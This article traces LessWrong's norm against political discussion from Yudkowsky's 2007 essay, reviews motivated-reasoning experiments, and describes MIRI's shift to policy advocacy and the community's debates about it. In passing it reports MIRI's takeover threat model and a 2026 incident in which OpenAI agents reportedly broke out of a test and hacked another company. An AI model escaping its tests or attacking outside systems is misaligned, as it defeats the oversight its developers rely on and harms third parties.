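# Rationalist norms against politics and MIRI's turn to policy advocacy

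## The 2007 essay and the norm LessWrong drew from it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published the short essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* on 18 February 2007. In it, he warned people who want to reason better against illustrating their points with party politics. Two years later he founded LessWrong, an online forum for discussing reasoning and the risks of AI, and its members turned his warning into a custom of keeping party politics off the site. People around the forum are known as rationalists, meaning that they try to reason with less bias, not that they belong to the philosophical school of that name.

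Yudkowsky also co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had a different name when it began in 2000. Its staff argue that a superintelligence (an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities) built with anything like present methods would pursue goals its makers never chose. They think humans could not stop it, and that it would kill everyone as it took the world's resources for its own use. For most of its history MIRI worked on this danger through technical research, but since 2023 it has focused on persuading governments and the public to halt the race to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky is known among rationalists for warning about what politics does to people's thinking, and how far MIRI's political work conflicts with that warning depends largely on what he actually wrote.

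### The argument of the essay

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that politics was a matter of life and death among early humans, and that it also affected their access to sex, wealth and allies. The side a person took in an argument could get him killed or let him kill a rival. Yudkowsky writes that people who argue about the minimum wage today are driven by instincts that evolved for those stakes. He cites no study and calls the reasons obvious. In a later comment on the essay, a reader asked whether any paper or model supported this explanation, and suggested that a general advantage in sticking to one's group would explain the behaviour just as well. The rest of the essay hardly depends on which explanation is right, because its advice requires only that people behave this way.

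In politics, Yudkowsky writes, "Arguments are soldiers." A person who has picked a side feels bound to back every argument that favours it and attack every argument that seems to favour the enemy. Conceding a good point feels like stabbing one's own troops in the back. He thinks scientists who weigh evidence evenly at work can lose the habit once a question has "a Blue or Green position". Blue and Green were chariot-racing factions in the Roman and Byzantine world, and rationalists use the colours as stand-ins for real parties. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for the general tendency to weigh evidence so as to reach the conclusion one's side prefers.

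Yudkowsky then uses an example from AI textbooks on nonmonotonic reasoning, the study of conclusions that a reasoner must be ready to take back. In ordinary logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, but it can cancel one drawn from a rule of thumb. Someone told that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The standard puzzle concerns Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are generally pacifists, and Republicans generally are not. Neither rule is more specific than the other, so the program needs a policy for such ties. It can commit to one answer or suspend judgement. Yudkowsky quotes the puzzle with "all" in place of "generally", and a commenter objected that this spoils it, because two universal rules applied to Nixon contradict each other.

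Yudkowsky, though, focuses on the choice of Nixon. Any two overlapping groups with opposite habits would have made the same logical point. He asks whether the author meant to stir up readers and distract them from the main question, or to make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses. He guesses that the author could not resist a dig at the hated other side, and compares the temptation to a chocolate cookie. As a result, some students will be thinking about the insult when they should be thinking about default rules.

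He draws narrow advice from the example. Writers making a point about science or rationality should avoid illustrating it with contemporary politics. If the point is inherently political, they can use Louis XVI and the French Revolution. If their subject is something like an attempt to ban evolution from school curricula, they can discuss it but should not blame the whole Republican Party, since some readers may be Republicans who blame a few rogues. He adds that this applies whether or not the party really is at fault.

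He also says he is not arguing that "we should be apolitical" or that his readers should adopt Wikipedia's rule of neutrality. He calls politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality", but a very bad one for learning or discussing how to reason well "unless all the discussants are already rational". A broader norm could grow from that last condition, because nobody on LessWrong claims to be fully rational already and a strict reader could conclude that the condition is never met.

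### From advice to norm

By January 2012 the strict reading was common enough that a member, thomblake, protested against it in *“Politics is the mind-killer” is the mind-killer*. He pointed to the last paragraph of Yudkowsky's essay and argued that members had drifted from its intent, which was to encourage less charged examples in discussions that were not about politics. Members now tended to downvote posts merely for being political, and he counted himself among those who had taken the message too far. He proposed relaxing the custom and perhaps opening a separate thread for political talk.

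Most of those who replied accepted his history but still wanted to keep the taboo. One predicted that a politics thread would not contain the damage, because members would label one another Blue or Green there and carry the labels into every other discussion and into the voting. Another was grateful not to know the politics of most people on the site. But one member complained that the taboo now covered democracy versus authoritarianism, feminism and the purpose of juries, which made some real problems very hard to discuss.

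A commenter in that thread observed that politics not only tempts people into bad reasoning but can also make bad arguments useful. Suppose a crowd is about to throw heretics to the lions, and some in it wonder whether a flight of birds was an omen against doing so. An honest thinker would say that there is no evidence for omens. A person who wants the heretics to live would smile, nod and remark that eagles are known to carry the most urgent omens. The reply accepted this logic but warned that a person who begins by "disingenuously defending" allies' false claims may end up believing them. On this account the harm comes from building coalitions, which a forum can avoid but an organisation that wants to change a law cannot.

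The taboo's defenders never thought it was absolute. In 2012, one described it as a scale of increasing downsides, with more leeway for members who showed that they knew what they were doing, and listed cases in which the forum could discuss politics if it really had to. These included a bill in the US Congress to regulate "FAI research" (work on "friendly" AI, whose goals are safe for humanity) and Vladimir Putin making cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of reviving them, compulsory for all Russians.

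Others thought AI was a political subject from the start. In a thread from late 2013, a member called it "distinctly weird" that people could discuss ethics and taking over the world and expect never to reach a political controversy. A friendly superintelligence would probably reduce the income and status of every current politician. Yudkowsky had once proposed building an AI to act on what humanity as a whole would want if it knew more, and any such design needs some way of weighing one person's values against another's, which is a kind of voting. Someone replied that politics is mostly a contest between tribes and moves too slowly to keep up with technology. They expected what legislatures said about AI to matter about as much as the record industry's campaign against Napster, the file-sharing service. They also said that people can still discuss a subject sanely if the parties have not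 yet claimed it. This last point is sounder than the prediction about legislatures, and it also implies that people will be able to discuss AI sanely only until the parties take notice.

 

In July 2014, Rob Bensinger's *Politics is hard mode* collected complaints about how people used the slogan and proposed a replacement. The fullest complaint came from the writer Miri Mogilevsky. She did not object much to the essay, but she had first seen its title used in comment threads to sneer at anyone who cared about politics. She also objected that leaving people to apply reason to politics individually deprives them of help from friends who are trying to reason well. And it was unclear to her what counted as "politics", for example whether the term covered a woman describing her experience at gatherings made up mostly of men.

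In a brief reply, Yudkowsky wrote that local community matters were exempt, and that in many places where he had written "politics", "national politics as seen on TV" would have been clearer. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's principle, "tug the rope sideways". In a national dispute, as in a tug-of-war, one more person pulling at either end changes little, while a sideways pull meets almost no resistance. He was therefore suspicious of people who make the standard national fights their top priority for discussion. This argument about where effort is effective is separate from the one about soldiers, and it leaves room for political work on questions that the parties are not yet fighting over.

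Bensinger was not satisfied, because factions can form over local matters too. He also noted that people tend to see the status quo as apolitical and only the objections to it as political, which makes a ban hard to apply fairly. He suggested calling politics "hard mode", as in a video game. Difficulty comes in degrees and differs from person to person, and the phrase is not an insult, whereas telling someone he is "mindkilled" amounts to calling him deluded. Bensinger stressed that he was not trying to get more people talking about politics.

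Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied that the phrase would do exactly that, since the natural response to hard mode is "Bring it on!" Players who fail at a hard game find out, but someone who reasons badly about politics can spend a lifetime thinking that everyone else is wrong. Alexander also reported median page views for his own blog's 2014 posts: roughly 3,000 for posts on rationality and transhumanism, about 8,000 for posts on race and gender, and about 16,000 for the rants he tagged as things he would regret writing. He concluded that LessWrong was "massively at risk of falling in love with politics". The figures measure readers' attention on one blog and not how well anyone reasoned there, but they support the argument that political talk crowds out everything else, which is a case for the taboo that has little to do with bias.

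That case shaped the written rules. When LessWrong relaunched in 2017, its *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines* asked members to keep "hot-button political issues" to a minimum, a milder restriction than the ban on threats, harassment and spam. The moderators reasoned that such issues spread fast and can dominate discussion, are often neither neglected nor tractable, stir emotions that make it harder for people to converge, and usually arise from news that will be stale in a few weeks. They also quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about politics as a terrible place to learn rationality, but stopped before the words about discussing it. Members could still write what they liked on their personal blogs within the site. One reader thought this drew the line in the right place because economics and voting methods would be welcome, while a post on race, gender or Donald Trump would have to be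 exceptional.

In January 2020, with a US presidential election coming, a moderator went further in the *Mod Notice about Election Discussion*. Posts about the election might disappear from the home page and the lists of recent posts, although their authors could still publish them on personal blogs. The moderator conceded that the essay had turned into "a norm a bit more expansive than the original post suggests", and gave three reasons for it. The first, which is Yudkowsky's own, is that political examples make it harder for people to agree on the abstraction behind them. The second is that political discussion can change who joins. If newcomers who care 80% about rationality and 20% about politics join a forum of people who care only about rationality, their political discussions attract people whose interests divide 60 to 40, and the drift can reinforce itself. The third is that members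 who dislike politics, or fear for their reputations, leave.

The notice was a precaution. Members who replied could not recall an earlier election swamping the site. One moderator remembered something close to a ban on political discussion, and another remembered a voluntary habit of avoiding it. One member asked whether the team had thought about making political discussion safer instead of discouraging it, since rationalists "can't avoid politics forever". A moderator answered that low-visibility political talk between long-standing members was often productive and that the rules aimed to protect it. A year later, *LessWrong Political Prerequisites* (Raemon, 2021) described an arrangement consistent with that answer, under which members should first read a set of posts on politics and take extra care to be charitable, and moderators would keep news-driven posts off the front page.

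### Testing the claim about reasoning

The norm rests partly on a factual claim, that people who reason well elsewhere reason worse when a question turns political. The best-known experiment on this is by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, and then a single table of invented results to interpret. For some subjects the table described a trial of a skin cream:

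| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The subjects did not see the last column. The correct answer requires comparing proportions. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 (75%) improved, and of the 128 who did not, 107 (84%) improved, so patients did better without it. A subject who answers quickly may conclude that the cream works, because 223 is the biggest number in the table. Other subjects saw the same four numbers with the column headings swapped, so for them the correct answer was that the cream helps. More than half of the subjects got the skin-cream problem wrong, and the numerate did better than the rest, as one would expect.

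The remaining subjects saw the same numbers relabelled as crime data. The rows were now cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns were cities where crime fell or rose. With the column headings in that order, the data count against the ban, which suits conservatives; with the headings swapped, they favour it, which suits liberals. Kahan and colleagues found that answers now split along political lines and became less accurate overall. They had set out to compare two explanations for public disputes over science. One is that people cannot follow the evidence, which predicts a smaller split among the most numerate subjects, but the split was larger. Their explanation is that the quick answer tempts everyone, but people look again only if their side dislikes it, and only the numerate can then find the right answer.

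The first half of this result is close to a direct test of Yudkowsky's advice about examples, because people did worse on the same arithmetic when the topic changed. The second half, which has held up less well, implies that skill with numbers helps people reason in partisan ways. That would be bad news for a forum full of clever people.

Ballarini and Sloman first reported failing to replicate the effect in a conference paper that tested a way to reduce bias. In *Key Insight* (2017), a guest author on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, disputed whether their study counted as a convincing replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues then applied the design to immigration policy in Western Europe, with 746 participants, in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019). They again found that people handled numbers worse when the numbers went against their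 politics, but they found no extra polarization among the highly numerate.

In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the original study with a large sample and committed to an analysis plan before seeing the data. They did not find good evidence that numeracy strengthens the bias. Subjects did lean towards the answer their side preferred, but in part of the data this bias was similar at all levels of numeracy, and in another part it appeared only among the most numerate. It is therefore reasonable to accept that politics distorts how people read evidence, but to doubt that it affects the most able people most.

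The design also cannot show why a liberal misreads the gun table. The liberal may be protecting the team, or may already have believed that bans work and so seen no reason to check a result that looked normal. The economist Michael Thaler found a way to separate the two explanations in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). Each subject first guessed the answer to a factual question on a politicized topic, choosing a figure that the subject thought the true answer was equally likely to exceed or fall short of. A source then told the subject that the answer was higher, or lower, than the guess. The source either always told the truth or always lied, and the subject had to judge which. By the subject's own estimate, a truthful source and a lying one each had a one-half chance of sending "higher". The message therefore gave no information about the source, and prior belief could not justify trusting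 one message more than the other. Subjects still trusted messages that favored their party more than those that reflected badly on it. The gap was wider among stronger partisans, while traits such as age, income and religion made little difference.

Thaler's result is better evidence for the essay's central claim than the gun table, and it points to partisanship itself, which is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by knowing which side you are on. The experiments are weaker evidence about a forum, because each subject faced a question alone, with nobody to point out a mistake. On LessWrong other members check the arithmetic, which could correct the bias, but they also vote and keep track of who belongs to which camp, which could make it worse. None of the experiments compared a community that bars politics with one that allows it. Nor did they test the moderators' worries about who joins and who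 leaves, or the fear from the 2012 thread that people who defend their allies' bad arguments for good reasons will come to believe them. Testing that fear would require following people into political work and measuring their judgement on other subjects before and after.

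## MIRI's move from research to policy and public campaigns

MIRI had changed direction several times before it took up politics. In 2000 it set out to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the technical problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning, including the rationalists. It then went back to research, but in December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that its latest programme had "largely failed". Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in late 2023, recounted this history in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* in January 2024 and announced that policy and communications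 would probably now take priority over research.

### Why MIRI changed course

Bourgon thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed before someone built a smarter-than-human AI. He wrote that most of the field was working on questions other than the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away, and that MIRI itself had not made much progress. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll answered by most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that human-level general AI was nine years away.

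He was more hopeful about governments than before. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 seemed to have moved the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose publicly without being dismissed as extreme. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in TIME magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs (the computing jobs that produce AI models), enforced by international agreement. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described its wave of public outreach as starting with that article, which was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

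In December Bourgon spoke at one of the US Senate's AI Insight Forums. His five-page submission, *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), argued that humans should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened the session by asking those present for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a doomsday scenario.

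Bourgon dated the change of strategy to 2023, although MIRI's later newsletters refer to a pivot in 2024, when he announced it. MIRI's first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands. The second was to explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support the first. The third was research, some of which would now support policy work. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to impose one later.

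He wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. Others disputed this comparison. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was still what MIRI did better than others, and that technical arguments aimed at government scientists and AI companies would achieve more over the next few years than philosophical ones aimed at the public. A commenter on LessWrong thought the pessimism rested on thin evidence, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein did without it. Someone answering for MIRI in the same thread conceded that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention"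 if they did not think alignment would come too late.

### The refusal to play the game

In May 2024, MIRI published its *2024 Communications Strategy*, written by its communications manager, Gretta Duleba. The objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most advanced kind, worldwide. Duleba's main audience was policymakers and their staff. She also wanted to reach the advisers they trust, particularly people with national security experience, and the general public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. The strategy also included technical readers, who were MIRI's most committed supporters and the only ones able to hold its arguments to a high standard.

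Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window, and build up credibility rather than lose it by seeming weird. She declined because legislators work by compromise, and she feared that compromise would weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive until it was useless. She thought they would pass a strong enough law only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, "including their children".

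She gave three reasons for being blunt. First, many other organisations were already building coalitions and trading concessions, and many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but published watered-down versions of their views, so nobody was speaking candidly. Second, audiences were numb to ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them. MIRI had therefore "opted out of the political theater, the kayfabe", a word from professional wrestling for the pretence that staged fights are real. Third, and most important in her view, only the full message could move people to take measures as drastic as MIRI wanted. She accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI as a result.

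Duleba said her team would not invest in protests or grass-roots organising, which she thought did not suit MIRI's strengths, though some staff protested as individuals. The team also would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, since he already had more demands on his time than he could meet. She asked readers to talk about the danger with friends and family, and to "vote with AI x-risk considerations in mind" (x-risk is short for existential risk).

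That request named no party or candidate. MIRI is a 501(c)(3), the US tax status for charities, so it may not support candidates and may lobby only within limits. Bourgon had already written that this status somewhat limited MIRI's policy work, and that MIRI worked closely with organisations freer to engage in advocacy.

A long comment on MIRI's strategy attacked the content of its message. The commenter understood several people at MIRI to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% if there was no global pause, and put it below 20% himself. He complained that their case relied on analogies and offered no new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe, so nobody could check it in time. Shutting down a whole field on such grounds seemed premature to him. A defender replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without being able to forecast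 the weather two months ahead. Someone else answered that the same scientists also make forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and that anyone would distrust them if they did not. It is fair to demand earlier, checkable predictions from an organisation that wants governments to act on its theory, and MIRI does not meet that demand by being candid about what it believes.

### The book and the treaty

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the "short, powerful book for general audiences" that Duleba had listed among her plans. The title sums up MIRI's view of superintelligence. They insist that the title is not hyperbole, and that people can still prevent the disaster because superintelligence does not exist yet. The book is as much a campaign document as an argument, since they wrote it in the hope of "rallying enough key decision-makers and regular people"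 to prevent that disaster.

Accordingly, MIRI published a draft treaty on the book's website when the book came out. The treaty was meant to show that a halt is feasible. MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which studies how a halt could work, later expanded it into a fuller draft of an international agreement. Much of the team's work concerns enforcement, such as whether inspectors could monitor the computing power that frontier AI needs or run tamper-proof checks on what a chip is doing. In a companion paper, the team compared four ways governments might respond to advancing AI and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

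People who otherwise agree on little endorsed the book, including the actor Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and a retired three-star general. The list is good evidence that the danger had not yet become a partisan issue. It is weaker evidence of support for the treaty, because a person can recommend a book without accepting its remedy.

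The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, but MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting it than it earned. In its appeal for donations that December, MIRI (2025) described journalists' reactions as often polarized, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, reviewed it for the libertarian magazine Reason under the headline "Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You" and described it as "an extreme proposal" to outlaw promising progress.

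### Money and influence

MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. It had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million in each of the previous six years, so the turn to politics changed what it spent money on more than how much it spent. The communications team grew from two people at the start of 2024 to about seven, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. For 2026, MIRI projected a budget of about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which now included most of its governance work.

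The December 2025 appeal was MIRI's first in six years, and it was partly a test of whether people who had paid for research would also pay for policy work and public campaigns. MIRI asked for $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $3.4 million, of which $1.8 million came from about 350 donors, more than half of them new, and the rest from a fund that matched their gifts. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

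MIRI's contacts with governments have grown too. MIRI (2025) reported that its staff were spending increasing time with policymakers in Washington, and that Bourgon had just testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. One MIRI researcher spoke about verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, and others helped draft the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. *Announcing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 MIRI had published an article in The Hill calling for the US government to lead a global halt. MIRI also urged supporters to ask their representatives to support a halt, and pointed them to a forum on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had streamed in April.

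MIRI's activities are easier to establish than their effect on anyone's views, and most of the evidence for that effect comes from MIRI. Its staff found conversations with policymakers "meaningfully more productive" in late 2025 than a year earlier, and several members of Congress told them that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI added that it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action. A potential donor who commented on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, with any effects it could identify.

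The best evidence from outside MIRI concerns Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recalled that Sherman held up the book in Congress that January. The Office of Rep. Sherman said in presenting his *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* that he had developed the bill in consultation with Soares and that the book's title summed up the risk. Sherman accepted MIRI's account of the danger but set aside its remedy, and the same text noted that an earlier call for a six-month pause had failed, "nor is any future pause likely".

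A bill much closer to that remedy followed in September 2026. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced that he and Representative Greg Casar would seek to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements to the same end, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The announcement does not mention MIRI, and a permanent ban differs from MIRI's final aim. Duleba had written that never building superintelligence would be tragic and that MIRI wanted people to build it once they knew how to do so safely. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) points out that most of the other federal bills of 2026 are far more modest. It treats MIRI's draft treaty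 as one of several rival proposals that advocates should have ready in case a disaster makes Congress willing to go further.

Congress has become more interested. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators and 120 members of the House who had made statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. An AI model did the first grading, and Amram checked the senators more thoroughly than the House. But MIRI's campaign is only one possible cause. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, described a surge of public attention over the following days, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI had also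 broken out of a test and hacked another company. In its autumn update, "Meeting the moment", MIRI wrote that "the global conversation on AI has begun" and cited the resignation, the calls for a slowdown and the incidents. MIRI may have prepared people to take such news seriously, but nobody has measured that.

### The advertising campaign

In November 2026 MIRI launched a public campaign called "Do Not Accept", made with the agency Don't Panic and planned for cinemas and for outdoor advertising in New York. The campaign's website imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. The first of its seven items is "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control", followed by an account of the OpenAI incident with links to news reports and an independent investigation. In other items, MIRI charges that the companies do not understand how their systems work and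 keep breaking their safety commitments. One example is Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause development it could not make safe, which the company dropped in 2026.

In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) welcomed the spending but doubted that the film would persuade anyone new to the subject. The film never defines superintelligence or gives a reason for its claim that superintelligence threatens everything people love, so the emotion only convinces viewers that extinction would be bad, which they already believed. Caleb Biddulph replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies, and that many respond better when the feeling comes first and the argument later. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because having none suggests that few people care.

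### Whether MIRI broke with the essay

The 2007 essay does not forbid any of this, because its advice was about political examples in discussions of other subjects, and when MIRI argues for a treaty, the treaty is the subject. Yudkowsky's later remark about tugging the rope sideways even favours such work, because in 2023 the political parties had not yet taken opposing sides on the question.

His description of arguments as soldiers sets a harder standard, because it applies to anyone who takes a side. MIRI visibly tried to meet it in 2024. Bourgon included a colleague's dissent in his own announcement, and Duleba looked for writers who "know how to restrict themselves to valid arguments". Mitchell Howe, whom she hired, wrote about these standards that December in "Communications in Hard Mode". The title recalls the phrase Rob Bensinger proposed to replace the mind-killer slogan. Bensinger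 had largely run MIRI's communications alone for the previous ten years. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe admitted to "many false starts" in trying to be both approachable and exact, and said the team would publish sooner in 2025, even when it was not fully satisfied with the wording.

There is a good case that this is still ordinary politics. Duleba defended bluntness as the approach with "the best chance of real success", which is a campaigner's reason, and politicians who promise straight talk also say they have no time for political games. Her first argument for bluntness depends on other groups doing the compromising, so MIRI is taking one role in a coalition and leaving the rest to its allies. Howe reported that his colleagues tested messages and consulted those allies on strategy. In 2024 the team would not invest in protests, but by June 2026 it was telling readers where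 to register for a march, though publicising a march takes far fewer resources than organising one. That summer MIRI was also running a daily news service, AI StopWatch, which covers jobs and privacy partly so that readers who do not worry about extinction will eventually listen to it on that subject too.

None of this requires anyone to say something false, and MIRI describes the StopWatch commentary as its writers' honest opinions. The man in the 2012 LessWrong thread, by contrast, pretends to believe in omens to save the heretics. The claim to have left political theatre behind holds up fairly well if it means that MIRI says in public what its staff believe, but MIRI still chooses its words, allies and occasions for their effect. The "Do Not Accept" site lists charges that all support one side, and even if each is accurate, a reader who wanted to weigh the evidence would have to find the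 other side elsewhere.

The political parties have begun to take up the issue. Sanders presents his ban as a defence against "AI oligarchs", and Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that he was urging candidates to start talking about it. If a halt becomes the position of one side, people at MIRI will have more to lose by conceding a point to the other. The most important concession would be that alignment research is going well, because MIRI's own representative said in January 2024 that this would make the case for government intervention much weaker. MIRI has since recruited writers because they agreed with its perspective and raised more than $16 million to warn about AI, so its staff now have more reasons to overlook good news about alignment than they had as researchers.

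## Arguments on LessWrong about advocacy and honest reasoning

Before MIRI changed course, members of LessWrong were already arguing about what advocacy does to people's judgement. In November 2022, Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working to slow AI down or make AI companies more careful, and they wanted 40 to 60%. They argued that a year's delay gives every researcher another year to work, including a few exceptional ones who they thought might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median, so many ordinary researchers would do more good by buying time for the best ones than by doing research themselves.

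Their proposals were mild compared with MIRI's later campaign. They wanted conferences with AI company staff, tests that would reveal dangerous behaviour before a model's release, and papers that turned abstract worries into experiments. They expected critics to say that persuading people is a poor way to find the truth, and replied that talking to sceptical experts would reveal their own mistakes. Linch, commenting on a copy of the post, objected to the arithmetic. If 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable, one more person trying to slow the larger group would naively have a hundredth of the effect of one more person working on alignment.

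### Habryka's warning

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, thought the advice would make the world a lot worse if more people followed it. In a reply to Larsen and colleagues that he labelled a quick rant, he predicted that a community spending most of its time on something like political advocacy "would very quickly go insane". He especially did not want young people to spend their first years in the field convincing others, because he thought they could not examine the ideas honestly while doing so. He also saw many temptations to exaggerate or lie for political power, and thought that giving in to them would drive away people of integrity and muddle the field's own concepts along with the public's.

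Habryka thought some of the confusion had already arisen without anyone lying. Researchers had forced arguments about alignment into the format of machine-learning papers to interest academics, and some readers concluded that the goal was to teach AIs moral philosophy. He also cited environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power as an example of a movement achieving the opposite of what it wanted.

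Someone asked Habryka why rationalists could not sacrifice a little integrity to win power while the world was at stake, and recover it afterwards. He answered that people who have given up some of their sanity care less about keeping the rest, so each sacrifice makes the next one easier. He also expected the years before superintelligence to be at least as tumultuous as the Covid pandemic. Rationalists had noticed the danger of Covid early but then, in his view, stayed locked down for far too long, and he did not think they had any judgement to spare. Another member argued that people who hand out political power want to know whether the recipient will abuse it, so they will avoid a group that drops its principles in an emergency.

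Habryka said that buying time was a leading candidate for what he should do himself and that he would welcome more people trying it, but the thought of a community of 10,000 all trying it terrified him. A commenter called TW123 shared his worry about inexperienced people but thought the field had to work on policy, because much of what decides how AI turns out is not technical. Another commenter pointed out that few of the proposals involved going around convincing people.

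That last point is fair, so Habryka's warning fits MIRI's campaign better than the post he was answering. It applies less to Yudkowsky and Soares, who formed their views over many years of research before they started campaigning, than to a newcomer who reads their book and soon asks a member of Congress to support a halt. But Habryka offered examples and predictions, and nobody in the thread had measured how advocacy affects newcomers.

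### Critch on the cost of avoiding power

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had argued in 2021, in *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, that keeping away from politics may also damage people's judgement. He thought rationalists had become biased against thinking about power, particularly about what happens when many people and many AI systems have different goals. Influential rationalists, at times including Critch, had deliberately avoided asking whose values a powerful AI would serve, because they feared setting companies and states against one another. By 2021 the companies and states were competing anyway, so he no longer saw a reason to avoid the question.

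Critch also blamed the reception of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, which he found cited in 32 well-rated posts. He quoted Yudkowsky's statement that he was not telling people to be apolitical, but noted that the essay opens with the warning that "People go funny in the head when talking about politics". Readers who doubt that they are immune to this effect may avoid the subject and never get better at it. Over time, the community may also fill up with people who dislike politics.

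Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, replied that Critch was conflating two activities. The first is studying how conflicts make everyone worse off and how people might avoid them. Christiano thought the community did a lot of this, and guessed that 10 to 20% of its work concerned situations with several AIs, compared with less than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. The second is working out who should have more power and trying to bring that about. The community did avoid this, and Christiano did so deliberately because he preferred projects that would benefit everyone. He read the 2007 essay as a warning against doing politics, not against thinking about the politics that others might do.

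Critch responded that the avoidance spreads. People who fear being manipulated, he argued, come to dislike anyone who seeks power, and then dislike thinking about power at all. He was also unimpressed by the comparison with ordinary AI researchers. He thought the people shaping the future were those most skilled at shifting the balance of power, a skill he believed rationalists mostly looked down on. His evidence was largely personal. At least five people he respected had told him they found it hard to think about topics on which their friends or colleagues disagreed with them.

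Habryka and Critch can both be right, since Habryka worries about people who campaign and Critch about people who refuse to. A forum can largely address both concerns by studying politics without taking part in it, which is close to what Christiano recommended. MIRI cannot do this because it is a campaigning organisation.

### Moderates and radicals

By August 2025, many people on LessWrong had moved towards activism. Buck Shlegeris, who published *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* that month, found it "pretty bizarre" how little they had discussed the risks to their own thinking. He works at Redwood Research, which develops safety measures that AI companies could adopt. He used "radicals" for people who seek costly restrictions on AI, such as MIRI and the protest group PauseAI, and "moderates" for people like himself, who look for cheap safety measures and try to get companies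 to spend slightly more on them.

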